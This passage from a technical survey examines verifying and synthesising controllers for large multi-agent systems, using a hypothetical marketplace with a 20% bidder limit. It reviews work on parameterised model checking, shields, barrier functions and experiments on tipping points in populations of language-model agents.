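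Replacing the share with a fixed number doesn't help. The environment could count bidders and raise an alarm at the 201st, but a limit of 200 bidders equals 20% only when there are exactly 1,000 agents. In a market of 10,000 agents where 5% bid, the 500 bidders would exceed the limit even though their share is below 20%.

The marketplace requirement also doesn't hold for every population size. With four agents, a single bidder is already 25% of the population. If ten agents each bid independently with probability 0.05 at each step, the probability that three or more bid at the same time at some point in 100 steps is about 69%. The large market meets the limit because of averaging, which a model that records only which states are occupied can't represent.

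Other parameterised methods do handle shares, but for different questions. In a population protocol, agents meet in pairs and update their states until they all agree on an answer. The agents can compute exactly the facts about their starting counts that can be written in Presburger arithmetic, which allows adding and comparing whole numbers. "At most 20% of the agents started as bidders" is such a fact because it means five times the number of bidders is at most $N$. An algorithm can decide whether a given protocol always gets this right, for every $N$. However, the agents may take arbitrarily long to agree, and their answer describes only the start of the run.

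Threshold-guarded protocols let an agent act once it has received a certain number of messages of some type. This threshold can depend on the total number of agents. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that fills in the right thresholds automatically. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) continues work on verifying such algorithms. The number of messages received can only increase, but the number of agents bidding at once can also decrease, like the counters in the undecidability argument.

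### Keeping approximate shares

The abstract model in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* (2016) gives each local state a weight, which is the share of agents in that state rounded to the nearest value on a finite grid. This keeps more information than a set of local states, so it can express a limit such as 20% of agents.

They apply it to robots choosing between two sites, A and B, where A is twice as good. While a robot is in the nest, it adopts the majority opinion among 25 randomly chosen robots. Robots spend longer promoting the better site. If a share $s$ of the robots in the nest favours A, the chance that a sample of 25 has a majority for A is

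$$\sum_{r=13}^{25}\binom{25}{r}s^r(1-s)^{25-r}$$

For $s = 0.6$ this is about 0.85, so if all the robots are in the nest, support for A rises from 60% to 85% in one step. The formula assumes that the robots in the nest vastly outnumber the sample, so the result covers only swarms large enough for this to be true. The tool took around five seconds to build the abstract model and check ten formulas about consensus and the robots' knowledge of it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the swarm always reaches consensus on site A.

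This conclusion can't hold for every starting point. The model allows all robots to start in favour of B, which leaves no A opinions to copy. The claim must depend on a restriction on the starting shares that the definitions don't include.

The rounding is also less safe than the theorem implies, because the proof assumes that nearly equal shares round to the same grid value. This can fail near the midpoint between two values. Suppose grid values are one percentage point apart and the share of agents bidding starts at 5% and rises by 0.4 points per time step. The model rounds 5.4% back to 5% every time and predicts no growth, while the real share passes 20% within 38 steps. The model also tracks only average behaviour, so it can't give the probability of a breach. It is in effect a mean-field calculation on a grid, with no error bound for the rounding.

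### Tolerating a given ratio of faulty agents

A share of agents is much easier to handle if it is fixed at the start. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, ask whether a swarm of any size still works when one robot in every $\lambda$ is faulty. They add a second template for faulty robots, whose variables can get stuck or change to wrong values. Before the run begins, the environment assigns the roles in a repeating order. For $\lambda = 4$, each cycle makes three robots healthy and one faulty. The environment only has to count to four, so it stays finite however large the swarm is. On the marketplace, this method could fix the share of faulty buyers at one in five, but it couldn't track the share of agents that are bidding, because they start and stop in no fixed order.

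They applied this to the alpha algorithm on the same 5 × 5 grid, with faults in the robots' direction, motion and detection of neighbours. The healthy robots are in contact again and again when one robot in four is faulty, but not when one in three is. The algorithm failed earlier even without faults, but here the robots start out covering all four directions, which rules out the failing run, where two robots go east and one goes west.

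Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe the swarm as tolerant whenever fewer than 33% of the robots are faulty. Their checks support this only up to 25%, because the method tests only ratios of the form 1/n, where n is a whole number, and so skips everything between 1/4 and 1/3. They report no running times.

### Agents with neural networks

The agents in all of these systems follow hand-written rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies agents that use a neural network to interpret what they observe and ordinary code to determine which actions they may take. Its method covers properties that hold after a fixed number of steps $k$, either in some run or in every run, but it doesn't cover probabilities.

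For these properties, the method always gives the right answer if it has enough time. This is because agents observe which actions occurred but not how many agents took each one. An extra agent can therefore copy an existing one without changing what any agent observes, so a larger population can do everything a smaller one can. It also means that an agent in this model can't react differently to 60 rivals taking the same action than to one.

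The test was a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. Guarding costs an agent two health points and resting restores one, but if nobody guards, every agent loses three. The network has one input, the agent's health, and two hidden layers of four neurons. The researchers asked whether at least two agents can survive for $k$ steps. Two agents are enough for $k=2$, but the colony needs at least three for $k=3$ to $5$, and any larger number also works. Kouvaros and colleagues call such a minimum an emergence threshold. The marketplace operator would need this kind of answer for the 20% limit.

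Checking colonies of two and three agents over four steps took six seconds in total and gave the answer for colonies of every size. A direct check of six agents had not finished after an hour. Properties about every possible run took longer to check. One check with three named agents over five steps took 37 minutes, and some others exceeded the one-hour limit.

The best-documented advance since then is a method for verifying systems of several neural agents that remember earlier observations, presented in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025). The method can prove properties with no time limit, such as an agent always staying in a safe region, and checks time-limited properties about ten times faster than earlier methods. However, its proofs apply to a given group of agents, not to every population size. For agents built on language models,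 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that most verification covers the plans of a single agent, and that no study offers a general way to combine proofs across arbitrary arrangements of agents.

The network in the guarding game has 38 weights and biases and takes a single number as input. A language model that is small by current standards has a billion, about 26 million times as many, and takes long transcripts as input.

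A prover can still fit a language-model agent into a template by ignoring how the agent chooses its actions. The template then allows every action that the marketplace would accept, so the proof holds whatever the model does. Such a proof could show that no agent ever has two bids on the same item, if the operator's software rejects the second bid. Showing that at most 20% of agents bid at once would require the software to enforce that limit too.

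## Building controllers that meet a specification by construction

Software could enforce the 20% limit by rejecting every bid above it, but this would turn buyers away at the busiest moments. An operator may prefer to act earlier, for instance by lowering a cap on how often each agent may bid as the market fills up. Correct-by-design synthesis can compute such a rule and prove how reliably it works.

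### From a specification to a controller

*Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual procedure. The first step is to translate the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and records what the specification still requires. The 20% limit needs only two states, "no breach so far" and "breached". If the operator also wants the share to fall below 10% within five steps whenever it rises above 15%, the automaton needs seven states: one for normal trading, five that count down the steps remaining, and one for failure. Existing software does this translation for temporal logics in which a finite run is enough to decide whether a formula holds.

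The procedure then pairs every state of the abstraction with every state of the automaton. The marketplace has 501,501 possible combinations of idle, bidding and withdrawn agent counts, which gives about 3.5 million pairs. Each pair records the market's current state and how long it has left to recover. Meeting the specification means never entering a pair marked "failure".

Dynamic programming finds the best action by working backwards from the end of the run. Let $V_k(x)$ be the highest probability of getting through the last $k$ steps without failure, starting from the pair $x$. It is always 0 for a failed pair, and $V_0$ is 1 for every other pair. Then

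$$V_{k+1}(x) = \max_u \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, u)\, V_k(x')$$

The sum averages over the possible next pairs $x'$, and the maximum picks the best action $u$.

For example, suppose a market is either calm or busy. When it is busy, the operator can postpone bids, which carries a 1% risk of a breach and leaves the market busy. Letting the bids through carries a 2.5% risk but makes the market calm again. A calm market can't breach the limit at the next step, but it has a 10% chance of becoming busy. Starting from a busy market, the probabilities of avoiding a breach are:

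| Steps left | Postpone now | Let through now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

Postponing is better with one or two steps left. With three or more, the operator should clear the backlog, because a market that stays busy faces the 1% risk again at every step.

The result is a table listing an action for every pair and every number of steps left. During a real run, the operator's software tracks which abstract state matches the real one and looks up the action. An interface function, as in composition, then converts it into an action on the real system. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the conversion is trivial because the real system receives the same input as the model. On the marketplace, the function would have to convert an abstract action such as "halve the rate of new bids" into a particular cap for each agent.

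### Allowing for errors in the abstraction

Dynamic programming gives a probability for the model, not the real system. An $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ simulation relation connects the two. If the outputs of the model and the real system differ by at most $\varepsilon$, they must stay that close after one more step with matching actions, except with probability at most $\delta$. This must hold for every pair of matching states and every action.

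The two errors enter the guarantee differently. To allow for $\varepsilon$, the prover tightens the specification, as in composition. To allow for $\delta$, the prover subtracts it from the probability once for each step until the task is complete:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{real system meets } \varphi) \;\ge\; V - \delta \sum_{h=1}^{T} \mathbb{P}(H \ge h)$$

Here $V$ is the model's probability of success and $H$ is the number of steps it takes to complete the task. If a robot finishes a delivery early, error stops accumulating, but if a limit applies throughout the run, error accumulates at all $T$ steps.

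On the marketplace, let $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.00005$. Over 100 steps, $\delta$ adds up to 0.005. The controller must therefore keep the model's share of bidders under 18% with probability at least 0.995 to guarantee that the real share stays under 20% with probability at least 0.99.

That $\delta$ is for the whole population. If the prover builds a separate relation for each agent, with error $\delta_i$, Wang and colleagues combine them as

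$$\delta = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1-\delta_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that at least one independent agent departs from its model. To get $\delta = 0.00005$ for 1,000 agents, each agent's error probability must be below about one in 20 million per step.

A limit on a share of agents can hold even if some agents don't match their models. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 allows 20 of the 1,000 agents to depart from theirs. If the agents are independent and each departs with probability at most 0.00005 per step, about five will have done so after 100 steps, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in ten million. The prover could then accept errors a thousand times larger for each agent. Wang and colleagues leave this kind of calculation, in which some agents may fall outside the relation, to future work.

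### Planning for the worst probabilities in a range

Dynamic programming needs a number for every transition probability, and an operator who estimates these numbers from data will get some wrong. An interval Markov decision process instead gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. At each step, the calculation uses the worst probabilities within those limits and picks the action that does best under them.

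In the calm-and-busy example, suppose the operator knows only that letting bids through carries a risk between 1% and 4%. The robust plan is based on the worst case, 4%, so it postpones bids with up to four steps left, whereas the earlier plan postponed them only with up to two left. With three steps left, the robust plan guarantees success with probability 0.970. This is lower than the earlier 0.974, but it holds for any risk in the range.

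In *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023) simulated a drone that had to reach a target in turbulence without hitting obstacles. The distribution of the turbulence was unknown, so they estimated probability intervals from samples. They compared the resulting controller with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, simulating 10,000 flights for each.

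When the controller was computed as if the estimated probabilities were exact, the drone succeeded much less often than the calculation guaranteed. Optimisation makes this error worse because it favours actions whose estimated risks happen to be too low. Controllers computed from probability intervals consistently did at least as well as guaranteed. Their guarantee comes with a confidence level because an unlucky sample can produce intervals that miss the true probabilities.

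Some unknowns have no meaningful probability. In another experiment, Badings and colleagues know only that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, so their controller has to work for every mass in that range. The number of agents on the marketplace that share an underlying model might be another such unknown.

Their abstraction also avoids the errors that usually grow with the length of a run. It allows an action in a region only if the controller can steer the drone from every point there to the same target point, apart from noise. The probabilities of the possible outcomes are then the same wherever in the region the drone starts. This requires close control over the system, which a marketplace operator doesn't have over other people's agents. The methods also assume linear dynamics, and the number of abstract states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

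### Twenty agents without a joint table

For 20 agents with 100 possible states each, the joint table of values has $100^{20}$ entries for each automaton state. The November 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues avoids storing it.

If agents move independently, the probability that all of them stay in their own safe regions is the product of their individual probabilities. A computer can therefore store one list per agent, 2,000 numbers in total, and multiply the relevant entries whenever it needs a joint value. If the specification allows several routes to success, the value is a sum of such products, with one term for each path through the automaton:

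$$V(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{z} v^{(1)}_z(x_1)\, v^{(2)}_z(x_2) \cdots v^{(N)}_z(x_N)$$

Mathematicians call this a low-rank tensor decomposition. Memory grows with the sum of the agents' state counts instead of their product.

Each agent must choose its action using only its own state and the state of the automaton. The algorithm uses a heuristic that improves the agents' rules one at a time, so it may miss the best joint strategy. The bound still holds for the strategy it finds.

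Wang and colleagues ran three tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, all with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| | Two agents | Twenty agents | Four delivery robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| States per component | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Memory for the full table (bytes) | $2.4 \times 10^{7}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{41}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Memory per product term (bytes) | 16,000 | 16,000 | 77,000 |
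| Error $\delta_i$ per component per step | 0.002 | 0.0717 | 0.0004 |

There were never more than 476 terms, so the largest calculation needed less than 40 MB.

The guarantees are much weaker for 20 agents that must all stay inside a fixed interval. An error of 0.0717 per agent gives a joint $\delta$ of about 0.77 per step, so subtracting it for two steps leaves no guarantee. A second calculation subtracts each agent's error before multiplying the agents' probabilities together. With the same per-agent error, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 0.23 after one step, 0.05 after two, or one in a million after seven, the longest run plotted. A finer grid would probably help, and the method has enough memory for one.

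The four robots had a more complicated task, delivering packages within 20 steps. From three starting positions, the guaranteed probabilities of success were 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162. Subtracting $\delta$ accounts for at most 0.064 of each shortfall from 1, so most of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task, the tightened target regions or the choice of strategy.

All the examples are linear. No agent's movement affects another's, so the agents are connected only through the shared specification. Wang and colleagues do not cover specifications that require agents to interact, which they leave to future work.

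The marketplace limit would be difficult for this method even if the buyers ignored one another. Each transition of the automaton has to be a list of conditions on named agents, such as "Ann's agent is bidding and Bob's is not". To write "at most 200 are bidding" in this form, the prover would need a separate transition for each way of choosing 200 bidders from 1,000, and the number of ways has 216 digits.

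### Limiting how many agents do something at once

Nilsson and Ozay (2017), in *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, synthesize controllers that satisfy counting constraints. A counting constraint requires that at most $R$ systems are in a given set of states and modes at any time. They use the method to schedule air conditioners, keeping each room within its temperature range while limiting how many machines run at once. The thermostat controllers described earlier follow a target for total power but have no such hard limit.

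They build one abstraction, use it for every system, and count how many systems are in each abstract state. If $w(s)$ lists the counts at step $s$, and $r(s)$ lists how many systems in each state receive each command, then

$$w(s+1) = B\,r(s)$$

where the matrix $B$ contains the transitions of a single system. The counting constraints are linear too, so the search for a controller becomes an integer linear program. Its number of variables depends on the number of abstract states and commands and on the length of the plan, but not on $N$. Nilsson and Ozay demonstrate the method on 10,000 systems that each switch between two modes, which gives $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations of modes.

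A plan that lasts forever would need infinitely many variables, so the program searches for a finite opening phase that leads the systems into repeating cycles. For the marketplace, a cycle might have five positions, with bidding allowed at only one of them. With 200 agents at each position, exactly 200 may bid at every step. If the positions hold 300, 200, 200, 200 and 100 agents instead, the group of 300 exceeds the limit every fifth step.

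When cycles of different lengths run together, their peaks can coincide. Checking every alignment of cycles of lengths 2 to 20 would take 232,792,560 inequalities. Nilsson and Ozay cut this to 5,100 by using the fact that cycles whose lengths share no common factor eventually reach every alignment, so their worst total is the sum of their separate peaks.

The guarantee is a proof, but it requires systems that don't influence one another and gradually forget their starting conditions. The systems may differ slightly, provided that

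$$\beta(\varepsilon,\tau) + \frac{d}{K}\big(e^{K\tau}-1\big) + \frac{\eta}{2} \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is what remains of an old error $\varepsilon$ after a sampling period $\tau$. The second accounts for differences between the systems, where $d$ is the size of these differences and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant. The third accounts for rounding to a grid of width $\eta$. The exponential is the kind in Grönwall's lemma, but it covers only one sampling period. Errors don't accumulate over the whole run because the systems' dynamics keep shrinking old ones.

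The plan is also open-loop, meaning the program computes it in advance for one known starting point and doesn't revise it during the run. Yin and colleagues note that such plans are enough when commands have predictable effects, but a controller for a random system has to react to what happens.

An air-conditioner operator can turn a machine on or off, but a marketplace operator can only allow or forbid a bid, not force an agent to make one. The cycle therefore enforces an upper limit on bidders whatever the agents try to do, but it couldn't ensure that at least 5% are bidding.

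### Shields for individual agents

A shield blocks an agent's unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. The safety proof is about the shield, so it holds however the agent chooses.

A single shield for a whole population takes a lot of computation to build. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each agent, and the agents don't need to communicate during the run. Their main test is a line of cars in which the front car drives unpredictably. Each car behind it senses its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

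Without assumptions about the other cars, no such shield exists for most of the cars, because a car can't prevent another from hitting it from behind, and a damaged car loses control. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by computing the shields from the back of the line. The last car's shield guarantees that the car never hits the one in front, without assuming anything about the other cars' shields. The next car's shield can then rely on this guarantee, and so on up the line. The reasoning isn't circular because each shield relies only on guarantees already proved.

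Researchers tried to compute a single shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields. At the full distance, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and copied it to all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They also applied the method to ten connected chemical storage tanks, which must not overflow and in some cases must not run empty. Those shields took less than a second to compute.

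The shields make driving more cautious. Each line of cars is scored by its total following distance, where lower is better. The best cars trained without shields scored 16,854, against 26,435 with shields, because they drove very close together, risking a crash. The shielded cars never broke the safety rule, while the unshielded cars broke it in a significant number of runs, even with heavy penalties for unsafe states.

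The proofs cover a discretised model, and the researchers had to supply the local promises by hand. They call finding them "an art". In the marketplace, an agent's own shield has no information about how many others are bidding. The five-position cycle would solve this if each shield allowed bids only at its agent's assigned position, because the 20% limit would then hold without any communication.

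### Barrier functions learned from examples

A barrier function $h$ measures how far a system is from danger. It is at least zero in a chosen safe region and negative in every unsafe state. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the marketplace, $h$ could be 200 minus the number of bidders. A rule that lets $h$ fall by at most a tenth per step would allow five additional bidders when 150 are bidding, and none when 200 are.

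In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) use the same function for every robot in a swarm. It takes the positions of a robot and its nearest neighbours, and a neighbour's influence must fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing range. They prove that a swarm of any size avoids collisions if the function satisfies the barrier condition in every state, the robots start in the function's safe region, and they choose actions that respect the condition.

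Such a function is hard to find for complicated dynamics, so the researchers train a neural network to approximate one. The training penalises violations of the barrier condition at sampled states. It labels a state as safe if the current controller avoids a collision for a limited number of steps. A network can satisfy the condition at every sample and still violate it in between. The researchers don't prove that theirs satisfies it everywhere, so their theorem doesn't certify the trained network.

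MIT engineers trained their controller with eight robots and tested it in simulation with more than 1,000. The success rate was over 95% in crowded two-dimensional scenes with obstacles, but somewhat over 55% in complex settings with nonlinear dynamics. They also flew eight small drones that swapped positions in mid-air. MIT News' *MIT engineers help multirobot systems stay in the safety zone* says the training method "can guarantee their safe operation in crowded environments", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

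The approach suits collision avoidance because every collision between robots involves two neighbours, so if each robot avoids hitting its neighbours, no robots in the swarm collide. It suits the marketplace limit less well because a breach involves at least 201 bidders, most of whom may never observe one another.

### What a marketplace operator can adjust

An operator could control which agents enter the market, how often they bid, what they pay, and whether trading continues. Synthesizing a controller for any of these requires the transition probabilities $P(x' \mid x, u)$, or at least ranges for them. The probabilities must reflect both how the agents respond and what the marketplace software does.

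Admitting or removing agents directly changes their number, but it can move the share of bidders in the wrong direction. If 180 of 1,000 agents are bidding and the operator removes 200 idle ones, the share rises from 18% to 22.5%. The model also has to cover every type of agent the operator admits, because a newcomer that behaves differently would invalidate the transition probabilities.

With a rate limit, the operator knows which bids the software will refuse, but not what the agents will do next. They may give up, try again later or bid early to secure a place. Retries create the same trade-off as postponing bids in the busy market. If agents retry, the abstraction needs a local state for those waiting to bid, or it will count them as ordinary idle agents and underestimate the next wave of bids.

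Prices affect bidding only through the agents' own decisions, so using them requires the most knowledge of how agents behave. Suppose a surcharge reduces an idle agent's probability of bidding from 0.05 to somewhere between 0.02 and 0.04. A robust controller can use the surcharge by planning for the worst case, 0.04. But some agents might take a rising price as a sign of strong demand and bid more. If the range extends above 0.05, the controller can't rely on the surcharge to reduce bidding.

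Measuring these responses takes a lot of data. Three local states, five prices and ten levels of market activity give 150 situations to test. To estimate a probability near 0.05 to within one percentage point in every situation, with 95% confidence overall, the operator would need roughly 6,100 independent observations of each situation, or more than 900,000 in total. Even then, ranges for individual agents don't show whether many agents change their behaviour together.

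A circuit breaker stops all bidding when the share reaches a set level, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. It stops bidding however the agents behave, but it has to act in time. If it takes one step to act, the operator must know how far the share can rise in that step. Under the 60-bidder rule, the share can jump from 6% to nearly 100% at once, so a breaker set at 15% would act too late. One set at 60 bidders would stop the market about once every twelve steps. The operator would also need to know how the agents behave when trading resumes, since all the waiting agents might bid at the same moment.

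## Jumps and tipping points in populations of language-model agents

One reason a marketplace can suddenly fill with bidders is that the agents' response itself jumps, as it does under the 60-bidder rule. The response then has no Lipschitz constant, so a prover can't bound the effect of miscounting by a single bidder.

In the mean-field market with attractors at 5% and 75%, the drift has no jumps, and its Lipschitz constant is about 0.63. But two markets that start just below and just above the tipping point at 20% still end up at different attractors, and the gap between them doubles about every 16 steps at first.

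Agents' responses can also jump without making the outcome depend on the starting point. If idle agents bid with probability 0.05 while fewer than 15% of agents are bidding, and never bid when the share is higher, the share settles near 5% wherever it starts.

Jumps and multiple attractors need different fixes because a jump invalidates the error bound, while the bound still holds for a fixed number of steps when there are two attractors. In that case, however, a small error in the starting shares or a run of chance events can determine where the market ends up. Experiments with language-model agents have so far produced better evidence of multiple attractors than of true jumps.

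### A pre-registered test of incentives

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether a population of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position $k$ paid $g(12-|k-12|)$, which peaks at $12g$ at position 12 and is zero at position 0. Position 0 instead paid a bonus $\gamma$, representing the control an overseer might apply. Agents also earned a dividend of 1 for sharing a position with neighbours.

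The prompt stated the payoffs and showed each agent its neighbours' positions. Qian shuffled the position labels separately for each agent so that a shared bias toward a particular number could not lead the whole group to the same position.

The law being tested is that the population's average distance from position 0 is proportional to $Vg/\gamma$, where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. It applies only if the agents stay spread out, so before the runs Qian set a minimum $V$ of 5.31, a quarter of the value for evenly scattered agents. Qian also required at least six of the nine combinations of $g$ and $\gamma$ to meet this and a few other conditions. Each combination had eight runs of 18 rounds, and the measurements come from the last 12 rounds.

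No combination qualified. The agents clustered in all 72 runs, with a highest $V$ of 4.85 and a median of 0.00. Under the rules fixed in advance, the formal verdict was "cannot answer", so the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the law. The average positions show what the agents did instead:

| Peak reward ($12g$) | Bonus ($\gamma$) | Peak reward ÷ bonus | Average position | Standard deviation across runs |
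|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8.4 | 18 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3.0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24.0 | 18 | 1.33 | 10.56 | 4.39 |
| 8.4 | 6 | 1.40 | 10.59 | 4.45 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 1.50 | 10.22 | 4.74 |
| 24.0 | 6 | 4.00 | 11.92 | 1.52 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 4.20 | 11.94 | 1.51 |
| 24.0 | 2 | 12.00 | 12.04 | 1.59 |

When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, every agent was at position 0 in every measured round. When the peak reward was much larger, the agents gathered at or near position 12. At intermediate ratios, from 1.33 to 1.5, most runs ended near the peak, but one run in each combination ended within half a position of 0, despite having the same payoffs as the other seven.

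Qian attributes these exceptions to sampling noise early in the run. But the same random seed produced all three, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. Other seeds also gave repeated results, with one group consistently settling near position 14.6 and another near 9.9. Something the seed fixes, perhaps the agents' starting positions, probably matters more than noise in the model's answers. That would help a prover, because an operator can measure a starting position.

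The experiment doesn't show where the flip occurs, because no combination has a ratio between 0.50 and 1.33. It also doesn't show whether the change is a true jump. The table would fit a steep but smooth response, or a smooth equation with two attractors, one of which disappears as the bonus grows. Qian concludes that smooth mean-field models don't describe these populations, but the results are evidence only against a law that requires the agents to stay spread out.

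Simple payoff maximisation would also produce the step. An agent that picks the position with the highest payoff goes to position 0 when $\gamma > 12g$ and to position 12 otherwise, even with no other agents present. Running one agent on the same payoffs would show how much of the step comes from interaction. The exceptional runs are better evidence of a collective effect, because those agents stayed together at a position with a lower payoff than the peak. The reward for being together may have kept them there.

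Two earlier attempts by Qian, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, also ended in "cannot answer". In one, with eight positions, the effect of the reward was too small to distinguish from noise. In the other, with 16 positions, the agents stayed scattered almost evenly regardless of the payoffs, so they had apparently not understood the task.

Qian also compared the effects of changing each incentive. At $\gamma = 6$ and $g = 0.7$, raising the bonus by 0.5 left the agents near the peak, while cutting $g$ by 0.5 sent all eight runs to position 0. Qian labels this result exploratory. It is formally inconclusive because its noise threshold depended on runs that met the conditions for the law, and none did. The changes were also unequal in relative terms, since the bonus rose by 8% while $g$ fell by 71%, which took the ratio from 1.4 to 0.4. The step in the table predicts both outcomes without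 assuming that the agents respond differently to the two incentives.

All of this comes from one author, one model family and groups of 20, so it is weak evidence about a market of 1,000 agents with different owners.

### Populations that agree on a word

Mean-field theory does much better in a game where agents try to agree on a word. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues paired agents at random and had each choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population.

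The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with one model per population and 11 pairs of words. An agent's local state is its memory, and five interactions with two words allow 1,365 different memories. For each one, they extracted the probability that the model would choose each word. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, the shares in a very large population follow

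$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j \;-\; x_k$$

Here $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The sum adds the agents that have memory $k$ after a meeting, and the last term removes those that had it before.

This equation is smooth even if each agent's behaviour is abrupt. Suppose an agent switches words as soon as three of its last five partners used the other one. That would change the numbers $P_k(i,j)$, but they are still constants, and the shares still enter only as products of two. If we measure a change in the population by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the shares, the Lipschitz constant of the drift is at most 3, however the model behaves. Under the 60-bidder rule, all agents switch at once because they watch the same total, whereas agents in the word game remember different partners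 and so switch at different times.

If every agent's memory contains only the same word, and the model then always repeats it, the population keeps using that word. Each pair of words therefore has two possible consensus states. The researchers tested the stability of each state by calculating whether a small deviation from it grows or shrinks. In their published values, both states are stable for all 11 word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but for only two pairs with Llama. Smooth dynamics with two attractors are therefore common in these populations.

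The outcome depends on the model in ways that testing single agents doesn't reveal. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settle on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his", even though single agents of all four models have nearly the same initial preference.

In simulations of between two and about 10,000 agents, early luck often decided which word won in small groups. As the population grew, one word won more and more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. This took only two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for one word pair with QwQ-32B. We would expect this pattern from Kurtz's theorem, because all the agents start with empty memories, so a large enough population follows a single curve to a single attractor.

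In a market of 1,000 agents, chance might therefore decide the outcome or have no influence on it, depending on the model and the choice the agents face. Qian's results for groups of 20 might also depend less on the seed if the groups were larger.

The equation accounts for most of the exceptions too. When Llama chose between "less" and "more", large populations never agreed, and the equation has no stable consensus for that case. The fit is worse for QwQ-32B and the pair "husband" and "wife", where a few small groups failed to agree. Flint and colleagues attribute this to one consensus state being unstable, but their published values show one state as borderline and the other as weakly stable.

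Most of this agreement is between two calculations that use the same table of probabilities, so it tests the averaging, not the description of the agents. The researchers checked the description separately by comparing 64 entries in the table for Phi-4 with three remembered interactions against 1,000 real answers each. Four entries differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran live populations for three word pairs, with results close to the simulations. The experiments did not include messages, prices or long transcripts. City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, describes mixed models and realistic networks as the next steps.

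### Predicting tipping points from single agents

The same approach can estimate how far a population is from tipping. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what share of agents must always use a different word before the rest of the population abandons the one it had agreed on. The threshold depends on the model and the direction of change. For one pair of words, it was 3% in one direction and more than 63% in the other. The threshold can vary from run to run in small populations, but in large ones it settles at the value the mean-field equation predicts.

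Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, applied the idea to groups of 32 agents that debated for eight rounds whether a claim about the climate was true. Fukushima first put 31,824 questions to single agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. If an agent reads $k$ messages, $l$ of them for the correct answer, its probability of answering correctly is roughly

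$$\sigma\big(h + \beta_T\,l + \beta_F\,(k-l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The number $h$ is the agent's leaning before it reads anything, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_F$ are the weights of a correct and an incorrect message. Each message counts for less as $k$ grows.

This response is smooth, but its steepest slope grows in proportion to the weights. As the weights grow without bound, the response approaches a jump at a hard threshold.

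The fitted weights also give a rough estimate, but not a proven limit, for the gain of an agent that reads messages. If the agent reads one message, replacing an incorrect message with a correct one changes the probability by at most 0.72 on the fitted curve. If it reads 12, each replacement can change the probability by about 0.15, for a total of 1.9. The total is below 1 only when agents read a single message per round, so the small-gain argument can't rule out growing errors when they read more.

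Applied to a whole population, the formula maps the share of correct agents in one round to the expected share in the next. The map's stable fixed points are the attractors, and an unstable one between them is the tipping point. For Llama, Fukushima predicted that the incorrect consensus would disappear once each agent read, on average, fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31. The prediction failed. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started on the correct side, that side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

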